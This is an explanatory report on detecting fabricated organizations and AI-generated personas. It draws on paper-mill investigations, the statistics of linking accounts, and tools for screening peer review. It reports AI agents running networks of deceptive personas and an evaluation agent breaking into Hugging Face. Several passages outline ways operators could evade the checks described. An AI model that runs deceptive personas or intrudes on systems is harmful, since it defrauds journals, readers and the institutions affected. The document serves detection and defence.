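# Detecting AI-made organizations and personas in markets and institutions

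## What a fabricated organization is and what detection has to show

A fabricated organization presents itself as several people working together when some or all of those people do not exist. It can look like a company, a think tank, a newsroom or a research group. Its operator may be a person, a company or an AI agent (software in which a language model plans and carries out tasks by itself). The invented members are called personas, and each has a name and usually a face, a career history and a few online accounts.

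People fabricated organizations and personas before generative AI. Paper mills, which sell fabricated or low-quality research papers and authorship on them, spread during the 2010s. Sockpuppets, accounts that one party runs but presents as independent people, are much older. Editors, journalists and platform staff caught many of these operations, and their methods are the best available guide to catching AI-made ones.

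Generative models have reduced the work of inventing people. An operator once had to write in fifteen different voices by hand and steal fifteen photographs. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do long monitoring jobs, openly uses 100 generated people, each with the same face, biography and interests across a mock professional network, a mock email service and other sites. It also includes generated logos for 91 companies. Other models can generate speech and video of a person speaking. Agents can then run the accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) lists messaging, browsing and phone calls among the things agents already do, and its catalogue of abuses includes a single agent that keeps up many apparently independent accounts. In the experiments reported in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), model-run personas kept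 their politics and manner from one exchange to the next, and were so consistent that this may itself be a clue that a persona is fabricated.

### Hard cases

A fabricated organization is presented as several people working together, but at least one of them does not exist. Many dishonest arrangements meet only one of these two conditions.

A real firm with invented staff counts as a fabricated organization under this definition. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the PR company Movchan Agency pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists. Such a firm can have a genuine registration, bank account and clients, so a check of the company register alone will pass it. The definition treats a forty-person firm with one invented press officer the same as a single owner with thirty-nine invented staff. Because of this weakness,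 it is more useful to report how many of the named people exist.

An invented firm with one real owner counts as a fabricated organization once the owner claims colleagues who do not exist. A sole trader who writes "we" on a website does not meet this definition, because the word is a commercial habit and names nobody. The same trader would meet it by adding a made-up head of research with a portrait and a doctorate.

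Most shell companies are not fabricated organizations. A shell is a legal entity with little or no staff or business, and it may well hide its owner, but it usually doesn't claim to have a team. Its directors may be nominees, real people who only lend their names, so a shell can seriously deceive others about its ownership without inventing anyone. It becomes a fabricated organization when someone gives it a website with a management page presenting a team it doesn't have.

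Impersonating a real firm is a different fraud, because the firm and its employees exist but the operator doesn't work there. A phone call to the real firm can confirm this, but that check isn't possible when the firm itself is fabricated. In practice, the types of fraud arrive together. One remote job posting drew AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam, according to The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026), and each of these needs its own check.

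A writer's pen name is one persona claiming to be one person, so it is not a fabricated organization, however the books are written. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, a study of the names that language models give to invented people, found a pen name with 88 books on Amazon and a machine-written author biography. Readers may feel cheated, but the author claims no colleagues. Adding an invented co-author, editor and publicist would make this a fabricated organization. Some scholars prefer to draw the line by intent. According to the research notes *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, objecting that the word "inauthentic" conflates disguise with manipulation and suits pseudonymous platforms badly. They have a point about harm, but it is easier to check whether the claimed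 people exist than what someone intended. The drawback of a definition based on existence is that it includes some harmless pretence.

The last case, a one-person business that openly uses named AI agents, will become common. It is not a fabricated organization as long as the people it deals with can tell that the agents are software. Brzozowski and Chung also found a site that sells expert personas and openly describes them as virtual. A customer who buys one and lists it as a colleague is fabricating a person, even though the name and face are the same. Disclosure on a page that nobody reads does little to inform people, and an email signed by "Maya, Partnerships", with no sign that Maya is software, presents Maya as a person to whoever receives it.

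### Machine-made, linked, attributed

Arguments about a suspected fabrication often confuse three questions: whether a machine made the material, whether one operator runs the personas, and who that operator is. Investigators call work on the second question "linking" and work on the third "attribution". Answering one of the three questions does not settle the others.

Detecting that content is machine-made does not prove who runs the personas, because real staff use the same tools. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). By the stricter measure of use at least once a week, the figure is 28% of US employees (surveys covered in Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Frequent users say they now spend less time writing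 (Gallup polling reported in Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that the AI-modified share of press releases on two large wire services is around 15%. The same method returned 2–3% for text written before ChatGPT existed, and those results were false positives.

That 15% limits how much an investigator can infer from machine-made text. Even if every fabricated firm puts out machine-made releases, and only 15% of genuine firms' releases are machine-made, seeing one multiplies the odds of fabrication by at most about seven. If one firm in a thousand is fabricated, the chance that a firm with such a release is fabricated is still under 1%. As more genuine firms adopt the tools, the multiplier falls towards one.

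A fabricated persona is also not necessarily AI-made, since human writers staffed the sockpuppet operations of the 2010s. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to monitor AI behaviour from public sources, a practitioner recalled that one social platform built for AI agents marketed its population as purely AI, but later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant proportion of the accounts.

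Linking accounts to one operator shows common control, but it doesn't show that the people or organizations behind them are fabricated. Communications staff post on behalf of real executives, and publishers run dozens of pages. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (2025) applied the standard techniques for finding coordinated inauthentic behaviour (groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them) to Facebook. It found some influence operations, but mostly it found media groups sharing news stories, activists sharing memes, advertising networks pushing gambling and scams, and large public groups that spammers had hijacked.

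A case against a suspected fabricated organization therefore needs evidence that the named people do not exist, as well as any evidence linking them. Non-existence is hard to prove. Brzozowski and Chung found stock photographs used as staff portraits on a clinic's website and treat this as unambiguous proof of fabrication. The photographs are persuasive when combined with the staff names, which matched names that a language model often invents. They would be weaker evidence alone, since a careless business can put a stock photograph beside a real nurse's name or leave a web template's sample staff in place.

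Attribution has to meet the highest standard of evidence. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) describe it as the methodical process of collecting and assessing evidence about who is responsible and approving it for publication. They found 520 platform takedowns in a public database and judged that about two-thirds clearly named an actor. In the rest, the platform removed the accounts without clearly naming the operator. The platform may not have known who the operator was, but commercial and diplomatic concerns also affect what platforms publish.

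Analysts who name an operator qualify the claim. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) sorts evidence into technical (who owns a domain, which network addresses the accounts used), behavioural (posting and sharing patterns) and contextual (what the content pushes and who gains). The analyst then states low, moderate or high confidence, and even a high-confidence attribution may be wrong. A false flag, a persona that one country designs to look like another's work, can mislead the analyst. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's presentation of work by Thiele and colleagues, large scale, elaborate content and careful disguise usually point to an actor with resources. That inference was fair when disguise took labour, but it is a poor one now that building a software benchmark can produce a hundred consistent fictional people with faces as a by-product.

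An investigator can also detect and stop an operation without learning who is behind it. When an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the company detected and contained the attack. But the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI, whose evaluation had produced the agent, and the source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations came together. Chocron and colleagues use the episode to show that the victim sees the agent's behaviour and the model's vendor sees the account, but neither can connect the two alone. If an AI agent runs a fabricated organization, investigators have to trace the agent to an account, and the account to whoever deployed the agent.

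### The arithmetic of linking

Most attempts to link accounts start from a shared feature, such as a rare phrase, a web server, or an odd posting hour. Even if the match would be unlikely between unrelated accounts, that alone does not establish a link.

Among n accounts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 billion pairs for 100,000 accounts. If a coincidence occurs in one unrelated pair in a million, a search through all the pairs will find about 5,000 by chance. A hidden group of 15 personas contains 105 pairs, so even if every one of those showed the same coincidence, only about 2% of the hits would be genuine. Several more common coincidences can be better evidence than one rare one if they are independent. If three independent coincidences each occur in one unrelated pair in a thousand, all three will occur together in one unrelated pair in a billion, and the search will produce about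 5 false links instead of 5,000.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) score each pair of accounts by how improbable its timing would be if the two acted separately. They cap the score at a level that an unrelated pair would exceed about once in 1.3 billion tries. In their largest network, with 90 million tested pairs, the expected number of chance pairs above the cap is 0.07. Two accounts need at least nine shared items to reach the cap. The paper also proves that combining M independent kinds of evidence of equal strength multiplies the signal needed for detection by 1/√M, so four kinds halve it.

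The estimate of 5 false links assumes that the three clues are independent. Multiplying their one-in-a-thousand chances is wrong when the clues have a common cause. For example, two accounts in the same city keep the same hours, write the same dialect and follow the same local news. Suppose the first coincidence has a chance of one in a thousand, but once it has occurred, the other two each have a chance of one in ten. The combined chance is then one in 100,000, and the expected number of false links rises from 5 to 50,000. The 5 billion pairs also overlap heavily, since each account belongs to 99,999 of them, but this doesn't affect the expected number, which is still the number of pairs times the chance for each.

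Busy accounts are one common source of this trouble. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, compared two pairs of accounts in data on a Cuban influence operation. Both pairs had nearly the same similarity in their use of hashtags, about 0.74 out of 1. Chance would produce such a match less than one time in a hundred for the less active pair, but more than nine times in ten for the more active pair, because people who post a great deal end up using all the popular tags. Silva and colleagues then multiply such probabilities across shared posts, hashtags and links. They acknowledge that these clues are not independent and that they do not correct for the number of comparisons, so the product serves to rank accounts and is not a real probability. Over nine operations, the ranking placed a real operation's account above an ordinary one about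 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, but for one Iranian operation the figure was 34%.

Unrelated fabricated organizations can share details because the same language model invented them. Brzozowski and Chung asked one 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude for two fictional experts 30 times, in different ways, and 23% of the replies named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. To a person comparing staff pages, two companies that both employ an Elena Vasquez and a Marcus Chen would seem to have the same operator. But if 1,000 unrelated people had each asked that model for a pair of experts and kept the names it gave, about 230 of them would have had this pair, which makes over 26,000 matches between unrelated people. The shared names are therefore good evidence that the model wrote the pages, but almost no evidence that the companies share an operator. The pair was also less common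 in later versions, appearing in no replies from one 2026 release and in 3% of replies from another.

The "one in a thousand" depends on how chance is defined. Iannucci and colleagues applied four definitions to the same 26 known operations. Under a definition that holds fixed only the period in which people were active, 84% of their data sets fell in the range where detection should be easy. That share was 36% under a definition that allows for crowds reacting to the same popular item. Combining clues also helped less in practice, because in a typical operation they could test the average pair on only 1.34 of seven kinds of action, and different members took part in different kinds.

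They warn most strongly that finding a tight cluster of similar accounts is not evidence of an operator, because such clusters turn up in almost every data set. When chance was defined to preserve each account's daily rhythm, one of their search methods found a group denser than chance in 190 of 199 data sets, but in only 112 did that group contain more of the operation's accounts than a random pick would.

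### Why groups leak

The number of pairs also makes the operator's job harder, because every persona has to be kept apart from every other one. Fifteen personas form 105 pairs. Suppose each pair independently has a 2% chance of exposing a link, through a reused phone number, a reply sent from the wrong account or two biographies with the same slip. The chance that no pair exposes a link is 0.98 to the power 105, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 88%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of personas, and what happens if better tools cut the chance per pair to 0.2%.

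| Personas | Pairs | At least one exposure, 2% per pair | At least one exposure, 0.2% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 15 | 105 | 88% | 19% |
| 30 | 435 | over 99% | 58% |
| 50 | 1,225 | over 99% | 91% |

If an operator's tools become ten times less likely to leave a detectable link between any two personas, the operator can run a group only about three times as large at the same risk, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the membership. This helps the defender and explains why an invented team is harder to maintain than an invented person.

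The 88% holds only if the pairs leak independently, and they often do not. If the only weakness is one server that hosts all fifteen personas, then either every pair is exposed or none is, and the chance of exposure drops to 2%. The expected number of exposed pairs is 2.1 in both cases. An operator with a single systematic weakness is therefore much less likely to be exposed than the table suggests, but an investigator who finds that weakness can link every persona at once. The 88% is also only the chance of exposing at least one pair, and tying all fifteen personas together takes at least fourteen links.

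### Only the caught cases are known

This skews the record of known cases toward careless operators. Suppose there are equal numbers of careless and careful operators, each running fifteen personas. Each pair of personas has a 2% chance of leaking its connection if the operator is careless and a 0.2% chance if the operator is careful. Investigators who catch every group that leaks will catch 88% of the careless operators and 19% of the careful ones, so about 82% of those caught will be careless. Large groups will also be overrepresented, because they have more pairs that can leak. A clue that exposed most of the known cases may be missing from most of the unknown ones, and investigators cannot tell from the known cases alone how many others there are.

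*Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025) reviews 83 studies of coordinated manipulation, which cover campaigns that somebody had observed. Pamment and Smith read 59 reports on influence operations. Three US-based organizations wrote half of them, and 26 simply cited someone else's attribution. Most such attributions trace back to data that the platforms hold and do not release. Actors in Russia appear in 49% of the reports and actors in Iran in 12%, but these figures reflect where platforms and researchers looked as well as who was operating.

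Iannucci and colleagues found signs of the same bias in their test data. They recovered the known operations best when they used the crudest definitions of chance, which ignore daily rhythms and viral posts. That should happen only if the accounts in those operations did not try to blend into ordinary timing. One explanation is that the platforms never caught the accounts that did blend in, so nobody labelled them. Another is the way the comparison accounts were chosen, with at most 100 posts each on the relevant dates. Either way, a good score on such data shows only that a detector can find accounts that were not trying to blend in.

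Generative tools probably widen the gap between the fabrications that are found and those that exist, because the ones found are those whose operators left in signs of a model's work, such as names the model often produces or, in one portrait that Brzozowski and Chung collected, a feather quill floating above a professor's desk. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking a sample chosen without regard to suspicion, or by planting the fakes themselves so that they know the total in advance.

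## How paper mills and invented scholars were found

Academic publishing has some of the best-documented cases of invented scholars being exposed. Journal submission systems store the names and addresses authors supplied, the reviewers they proposed, and every review with its date, so investigators can check a paper years after it was published.

Paper mills have a commercial reason to invent scholars. Their customers are usually real researchers who need publications for a promotion or a bonus. *Paper mills* (Abalkina and Bishop, 2023) quotes prices of 180 to 5,000 euros for a place in an author list at one Russia-based mill and 1,600 to 26,300 dollars at one associated with China. To get its papers accepted, a mill has to get them through peer review, in which an editor asks outside experts to judge the work. Many journals ask authors to suggest these experts and supply their email addresses.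 A mill can therefore review its own paper by suggesting an invented expert with an email address it controls.

### Suggested reviewers at SAGE and Springer

In May 2013 an author who had submitted a paper to the *Journal of Vibration and Control* told its editor-in-chief, Ali Nayfeh, about emails from two people who claimed to be reviewing it. Reviewers do not normally write to authors, and these two used Gmail accounts. According to Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a reprint of a 2014 *Nature* feature, the journal's publisher, SAGE, wrote to the Gmail addresses and to the institutional addresses of the scientists whose names were on the emails, asking for proof of identity and a list of publications. One scientist replied that he had not sent the email and did not work in the field.

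That reply exposed one false identity, and SAGE used its own records to find the rest. The Gmail addresses belonged to accounts in ScholarOne, the journal's software for submissions and reviews, so staff could find every paper that listed those accounts as author or reviewer. They compared the wording of the reviews, the reference lists, the details of reviewers whom authors had nominated, and how long each review had taken, which was sometimes only a few minutes. These comparisons led to more accounts, 130 in total. The investigation took 14 months and involved about 20 people.

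The fraud needed little skill because ScholarOne emailed login details to whatever address the nominating author had supplied, and anyone who opened that email could sign in under the nominated name without a further check. In its announcement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014), SAGE says that Peter Chen, an engineer at a university in Taiwan, had created several aliases with different addresses and had reviewed his own paper under one of them at least once. SAGE put the accusations to him, found his answers unsatisfactory and brought in his university. He resigned in February 2014 and later took sole responsibility in a statement. SAGE retracted 60 articles, most of which had originally been reviewed only by reviewers their authors had nominated.

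Some of the 130 suspected fake accounts may have used real people's names. SAGE wrote of "assumed and fabricated identities", and the scientist who answered its email was real. If the operator borrowed a real person's name, that person can deny writing the review, but to confirm that a person was invented, an investigator has to ask an institution.

SAGE found 17 more bad papers the following year, again by writing to the supposed reviewers. Retraction Watch's *17 retractions from SAGE journals bring total fake peer review count* (2015), from a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, describes how an associate editor noticed in December 2014 that a reviewer suggested by a paper's authors had a non-institutional email address. The editor independently found the reviewer's institutional address and learned that the reviewer had not submitted a review. SAGE then searched all its journals for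 reviewer accounts that the same authors had used. It also wrote to those authors, using both the addresses they had submitted and institutional ones it found online. One listed co-author replied that he had not written one of the papers.

Springer announced 64 retractions in August 2015. Vence's *Another Mass Retraction* reports that they began with an editor who, in November 2014, noticed irregularities in the reviewers whom submitting authors had suggested. The names were those of real researchers, but the email addresses looked bogus. Springer then examined articles whose authors had suggested their own reviewers and found fabricated review reports behind 64 articles in ten journals, according to its statement, *Retraction of articles from Springer journals* (2015).

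The Springer case was harder to attribute. A spokesperson quoted in Retraction Watch's *64 more papers retracted for fake reviews, this time from Springer journals* (2015) said that agencies offering editing and submission help may have been involved, and that some authors may not have known. Springer encouraged authors to resubmit if their institutions cleared them. An invented reviewer therefore shows that someone corrupted the review, but that person may not be the paper's author.

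A careful operator could now remove most of the clues that these investigators used. In 2012, before the SAGE case, the plant researcher Hyung-In Moon was caught because many of his "reviewers" answered within 24 hours, and journals retracted 28 of his papers. An operator can easily avoid this by waiting three weeks to return each review. A language model can write a hundred reviews that discuss the specifics of each paper and have no sentences in common, which weakens the software that publishers have since tried for finding duplicated reviews. The operator can also use email addresses on a private domain instead of Gmail.

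Reviewer nominations are harder to hide, because the journal records who suggested whom and the operator cannot edit those records. A mill that wants its own reviewers has to keep suggesting them, at least until editors begin to find them unprompted. A reviewer suggested only by a few connected authors is therefore still a usable clue, though a weak one, since honest specialists in small fields also suggest one another. The operator could make the pattern less obvious by also nominating some genuine reviewers, but those reviewers may recommend rejection. In a case described by COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, three guest editors used nine fake accounts to review manuscripts for special issues, sometimes alongside legitimate reviewers.

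### Personas that vouched for other personas

One paper mill used some of the same names for authors and reviewers. In *Paper Mill Use of Fake Personas to Manipulate the Peer Review Process*, Kersjes studied 55 articles that his employer, Springer Nature, had traced to the mill, which probably operated from China. The articles appeared between September 2013 and August 2020 in four of the publisher's mathematics journals, including *Fixed Point Theory and Applications*. All four journals asked authors to suggest reviewers.

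Outsiders noticed parts of this network before Kersjes mapped it. Retraction Watch's *Fake peer review, made-up author take down a paper* (2020) covers a 2015 article whose corresponding author thanked the mathematics school at Nagoya University for its hospitality during a visiting professorship. Smut Clyde (2020), a pseudonymous writer on research fraud, linked four retractions to two untraceable corresponding authors, Ikudol Miyamoto and Beatriz Ychussie, supposedly of Nagoya and of Roskilde University in Denmark, respectively. Both universities rejected the affiliations. A *Nature* feature excerpted in Briefly's *How to spot fake scientists and stop them from publishing papers* identifies Ychussie as one of the network's 26 personas.

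Springer Nature confirmed all 26 personas by asking the institutions they had listed, which replied that these people did not work there. The replies prove only that the affiliations were false, and a real mathematician could claim a post she does not hold. But 26 false claims among people who keep reviewing and citing one another are very hard to explain that way. The number is probably a minimum, since the investigators could count a persona only if they asked its institution and got a clear answer.

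Kersjes then mapped who had reviewed and cited whom, and the map shows how the mill grew:

1. The mill got two personas into print early on, as co-authors of published articles.
2. It submitted further papers under new personas and suggested the published ones as reviewers.
3. Those reviewers helped the papers through, so some of the new personas became published authors too, and the mill could suggest them next.

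Submissions rose from two in 2013 to a peak of twelve in 2016. By the end, 13 of the 26 invented personas had publications. Editors had invited these 13 to review the network's articles 68 times, about five times each, and the 13 without publications 25 times, about twice each. The 93 invitations were for 55 articles.

An editor who looks up a suggested reviewer will usually want to see papers in the field. If the persona is published, the editor finds papers that the journal itself accepted by mistake and is reassured. This is the most likely reason that published personas received 68 invitations and unpublished ones received 25, but two other factors would also widen the gap. Published personas had often been in circulation longer, and the mill had good reason to suggest them more often. Kersjes counts invitations, not suggestions, so his figures cannot separate the editors' preference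 from the mill's. The 25 invitations also show that editors sometimes invited personas with no publications.

The same trick was used outside this network in the COPE case, where the three guest editors also listed their fake reviewers as authors on some submissions, presumably to make the identities more credible. Each act of vouching leaves a record that connects two personas, so once one proves false, investigators can then check the reviewers it suggested and the authors it approved.

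Even a careful operator with current AI tools could not easily pass off an invented person as working at a real university if someone asked the university. A model can produce a face, a publication list and a plausible personal website, but it cannot add a name to the university's payroll. People still try. Retraction Watch's *What's in a name* (2023) reports two apparently bogus co-authors whose claims to posts at Clemson University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison lasted because nobody asked the universities. One had at least nine publications and the other had twelve.

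An operator who invents a scholar does better not to name a real university, because anyone can ask it whether the scholar works there. Retraction Watch's *A college that doesn't exist. An email address that goes dark* (2022) describes an author, Templeton, who claimed to work at Glen Liberty Community College in Scottsbluff, Nebraska. No such college seems to exist there or anywhere else, and the lack of any trace was suspicious. Today an operator could generate the college as well, with a website, a staff directory and an AI agent that answers the registrar's email and confirms Templeton's employment. An investigator who contacted the college would then only get the operator's own answer. The check works if the investigator has independent grounds for believing the institution exists and finds its contact details somewhere other than in the submission. Stricter identity checks try to guarantee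 both conditions.

### Email domains that did not match

Email addresses exposed the largest of these networks. Bastian Michel, editor of the *European Constitutional Law Review*, alerted Anna Abalkina, a social scientist at the Freie Universität Berlin, to suspicious articles from Eastern Europe and post-Soviet countries. He also pointed her to a comment on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers, about the unusual email addresses in one article. Abalkina began searching for articles in which an author's email address indicated a different country or university from the author's own.

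Abalkina extended the search with a snowball method. She searched for each odd domain in Dimensions, a publication database with full-text search, and found further articles that used it. Those articles contained other odd domains, which she searched for in turn. By January 2023 she had found 35 suspicious domains in more than 1,100 articles. She named the mill Tanu.pro after the domain it used most. *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, which she later wrote with Svetlana Kleiner of Springer Nature, raises the count to more than 60 domains and 1,517 papers in 380 journals, with more than 4,500 listed authors.

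A shared private domain is much stronger evidence of a link between authors than a shared writing habit or posting hour. Two unrelated authors in Kazakhstan might use the same phrase, but they are very unlikely to use the same obscure domain that imitates a foreign university's name. Identifying one such domain can also expose a whole group at once, because about 25 papers were linked to each.

Six of the papers had appeared in one psychology journal that publishes its peer reviews, so Abalkina and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop could use the reviews as independent evidence to test the suspicion. Reviews were available for five of the six. The named reviewers had no publications on Web of Science, a large citation index, and did not appear on the websites of the institutions they claimed. Their comments were vague and sometimes identical, and they repeatedly asked authors to "refresh" the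 reference list. In seven of the nine pairs of reviews on record, both reviews arrived on the same day, and in the other two they arrived a day apart. For comparison, Abalkina drew ten other papers at random from the journal's 2021 output. Their paired reviews arrived between 7 and 232 days apart, averaging about 51.

The publisher, Wiley, retracted all six in January 2023, less than five months after Abalkina and Bishop posted their findings as a preprint. Retraction Watch's *How fishy email addresses tipped off a sleuth to a paper mill* (2023) reports that Wiley wrote to the authors at the addresses in its submission system and none replied. This check is weaker than SAGE's, because messages to those addresses may go to the mill, and real researchers also ignore emails or change accounts. A denial from someone at an independently found address is much stronger evidence than silence.

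Most of Tanu.pro's authors appear to be real people. Abalkina and Kleiner compared 77 of its papers in Springer journals with 77 randomly chosen papers matched by journal, year and number of authors. In the Tanu.pro group, 44% of the scholars held senior posts such as professor or head of department, against 30% in the comparison group, so they look like customers. The mill seems to have invented mainly the reviewers and the addresses it used to pose as the authors, though Retraction Watch could find no online presence for the authors listed on some of the psychology papers.

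An odd email address did not prove misconduct by itself. Springer's editors could not retract 20 of the 77 papers under COPE's guidelines, because the email was the only problem or nearly the only one. Who was behind the papers also remained disputed. Slashdot's *Europe's Largest Paper Mill*, quoting *Nature*, ties the papers to a network of Ukrainian companies. One company, Scientific Publications, denies using any of the domains, according to Holistic News' *1500 Papers, 46 Countries. A Ukrainian Paper Mill Has Been Exposed*.

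The mismatched domain is the easiest clue to remove in these cases, and removing it takes no AI. The operator can register a domain in the right country and use a new one for each paper, so a snowball search would have no shared domain to follow. Abalkina and Bishop warn that mills change their methods as soon as somebody publicises them. Requiring an institutional address makes impersonation harder, but Pesquisa FAPESP describes impersonators who obtain such addresses and use them to set up fake reviewer profiles.

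Investigators still have two advantages. Operators can't change addresses that journals have already printed, so someone who recognises a pattern in 2022 can use it to find papers from 2017. People who make up addresses in bulk also tend to follow a rule. In another mill's output, 48.5% of the corresponding authors' addresses had the number 11, 12, 22, 66 or 666 after the name, a pattern that a person would have to look at hundreds of papers to notice. Language models produce similar patterns when they invent names, although an operator who knows this can take names from a real directory instead.

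### A citation alert

The most recent of these investigations began when Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked recent citations of her work on Google Scholar. One led to an article on SSRN, a server for preprints (papers posted without peer review). The article was a copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes, apparently reworded by a language model. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that none of the article's six listed authors existed. Three were listed as working at the universities of Michigan, Reykjavik and Heidelberg, where the three real authors worked.

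The copy included references that the original did not need, many of them to unrelated work, which suggested that its purpose was to raise citation counts. Yuze Hao of Inner Mongolia University benefited most. Liebel then traced the 91 citations of one of Hao's most cited works, a 2025 conference submission, and found that all but four came from preprint servers. He found no reference to Hao in any of the supposed citing articles on arXiv, but on SSRN he found 15 fake papers that did cite the work.

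Liebel showed that the 15 papers were copies by searching Google Scholar for technical terms and distinctive words that a language model would be unlikely to change, which quickly brought up the originals. Older mills ran stolen text through synonym software, which turned "sulphuric acid" into "sulphuric corrosive" and left nonsense that readers could spot. Language models paraphrase much better, but they keep the technical vocabulary that Liebel searched for. The 15 papers also listed invented authors at real universities, and most first authors had Outlook or fake institutional email addresses. SSRN has since removed all 15.

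Nobody has established who uploaded the papers. Hao denies any involvement. He says he noticed abnormal citations in November 2025 and asked the servers to remove the papers, and he suspects somebody impersonated him. Jiaming Pei, a postgraduate student at the University of Sydney whose work the first copy also cited often, denies involvement too and asked SSRN to take the article down. Liebel and Baltes acknowledge that somebody could run such a scheme to discredit a colleague. The citations link the papers to a beneficiary, who may be the operator, a customer or the target. SSRN's account records might narrow this down, but outsiders cannot see them.

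O'Brien received the alert because the copy still cited her, so the operator could easily have prevented it by removing references to the victims. Current models can also write a paper from scratch, which would leave no original for Liebel's searches to find.

The citation pattern is harder to remove, because citations may be what the mill sells. If a customer pays for 90 citations, 90 citations have to appear somewhere. An operator can spread them over more papers, which now cost little to produce, place them where they are relevant, and add citations to uninvolved researchers as decoys. The decoys also help the operator by putting innocent people under suspicion. Kersjes's mill instead apparently used citations to build up its personas' standing, and 48 of its 55 articles cited at least two articles by other personas. A mill that wants only accepted papers could stop doing this, though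 its personas would lose some credibility. SAGE's ring had also been detected through authors who cited one another at an unusual rate.

### How long the schemes ran

The dates below run from the earliest known activity to the first known detection, which is earlier than the retractions.

| Scheme | Earliest known activity | First known detection | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE review ring | 2010 | May 2013 | About 3 years |
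| Springer's 64 articles | Not given in Springer's statement | November 2014 | Unknown |
| Kersjes's 26 personas | September 2013 | By March 2020 | Up to 6½ years |
| Tanu.pro | 2017 | 2022 | About 5 years |
| Copy of O'Brien's preprint | October 2025 | By January 2026 | About 3 months at most |

Nature World News (2014) dates the start of the SAGE ring to 2010, and Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014) puts the 60 articles within a four-year period. The figure for Kersjes's network is an upper limit because it uses March 2020, when Retraction Watch reported a retraction, and the publisher must have become suspicious earlier. The network's last article came out in August 2020, five months after that report. Tanu.pro papers kept appearing until 2025, three years after Abalkina found the pattern.

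O'Brien's three months can't be fairly compared with the other cases because they measure only how long one copied article lasted, using the preprint date given in The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*. The scheme behind the article may be older. The article also had a victim who was likely to notice it, and the mills that lasted for years mostly had no such victim. Their customers had paid for the result, and few readers would look closely at a weak paper on fixed-point theory. Each journal also handled few of a mill's papers. Tanu.pro's 1,517 papers averaged four per journal over eight years, and few editors would be alarmed by four slightly odd email addresses.

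Finding a scheme also doesn't remove its papers. Abalkina and Kleiner cite an estimate that 400,000 published studies came from paper mills, of which publishers had retracted or corrected only 56,000. Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds* summarises a 2026 analysis in which *Nature*'s journalists went through more than 600 advertisements for authorship and matched them to 53 published papers, five of which journals had retracted.

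## How well journals' screening tools work

Retraction comes late, so publishers now try to catch fabricated papers and reviews before publication, using screening software that flags suspicious ones for a person to examine. Each tool looks for some habit of known paper mills, such as copying reviews or reusing a template, and becomes less useful when the mills drop that habit. Flagging a genuine paper also takes staff time and can harm its authors.

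### Copied reviews

A paper mill that runs dozens of reviewer accounts has to produce a report for every paper they review, and the easiest way is to copy. Independent experts almost never send a journal the same paragraph, so Adam Day, a data scientist at SAGE, searched the publisher's records for repeated text in reviews. He says in Retraction Watch's *How to find evidence of paper mills using peer review comments* (2022) that an "eagle-eyed editor" prompted the work.

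Day's *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022) covers 218,204 comments that 62,794 reviewer accounts made on 66,815 articles in 19 journals. Day left out comments recommending rejection, which a paper mill has little reason to write about its own papers, and ran six searches on the rest. The simplest looked for identical comments, took less than a second and found 29 accounts. A slower one scored how similar comments were, took more than nine hours and found 204 accounts, though many were isolated pairs. Another looked for sentences containing the same mistake, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same words. The last started from the accounts already found and looked for others that had used similar sentences.

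In all, 357 accounts, or about 0.6%, had submitted duplicate or partly duplicate comments. Much of this copying was innocent, since referees share templates, board members quote one another, and one referee may have two accounts. With nearly two billion pairs of accounts in the data, a few pairs could also match by chance. Day therefore gave more weight to groups, and one cluster of 47 accounts had shared comments many times. He checked a few of the articles these accounts had reviewed and found that editors had rejected some manuscripts because they suspected a mill. He assumes that a mill controlled all 47 accounts, but he did not confirm each one.

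Staff can use one fake account to find every manuscript it reviewed and every author who recommended it, as in SAGE's earlier investigation. The 47 accounts in Day's study had reviewed 77 articles, and a comparatively large number of authors had used them. Copied text is also stronger evidence when the author under review recommended one of the referees, because a shared template is then a less likely explanation for two referees sending in the same comment.

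The 77 articles are about 0.1% of those in the data. Either mills rarely targeted these journals or most mills wrote a new review each time. Day points out that fraudsters can escape his searches by making every comment unique, and that some may already have done so.

The physics publisher IOP Publishing piloted a tool for finding copied peer reviews, the Duplicate Review Checker, in 2024 and now uses it on all its own journals (Holst, 2026, *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews*). The tool has processed about half a million reports going back to 2020. In nearly 2,500 of them, or 0.5%, more than 60% of the content closely matched other reviews. According to IOP Publishing's *Duplicate Review Checker*, staff investigate each flagged report, and if they confirm the copying, they discard the report and appoint new reviewers.

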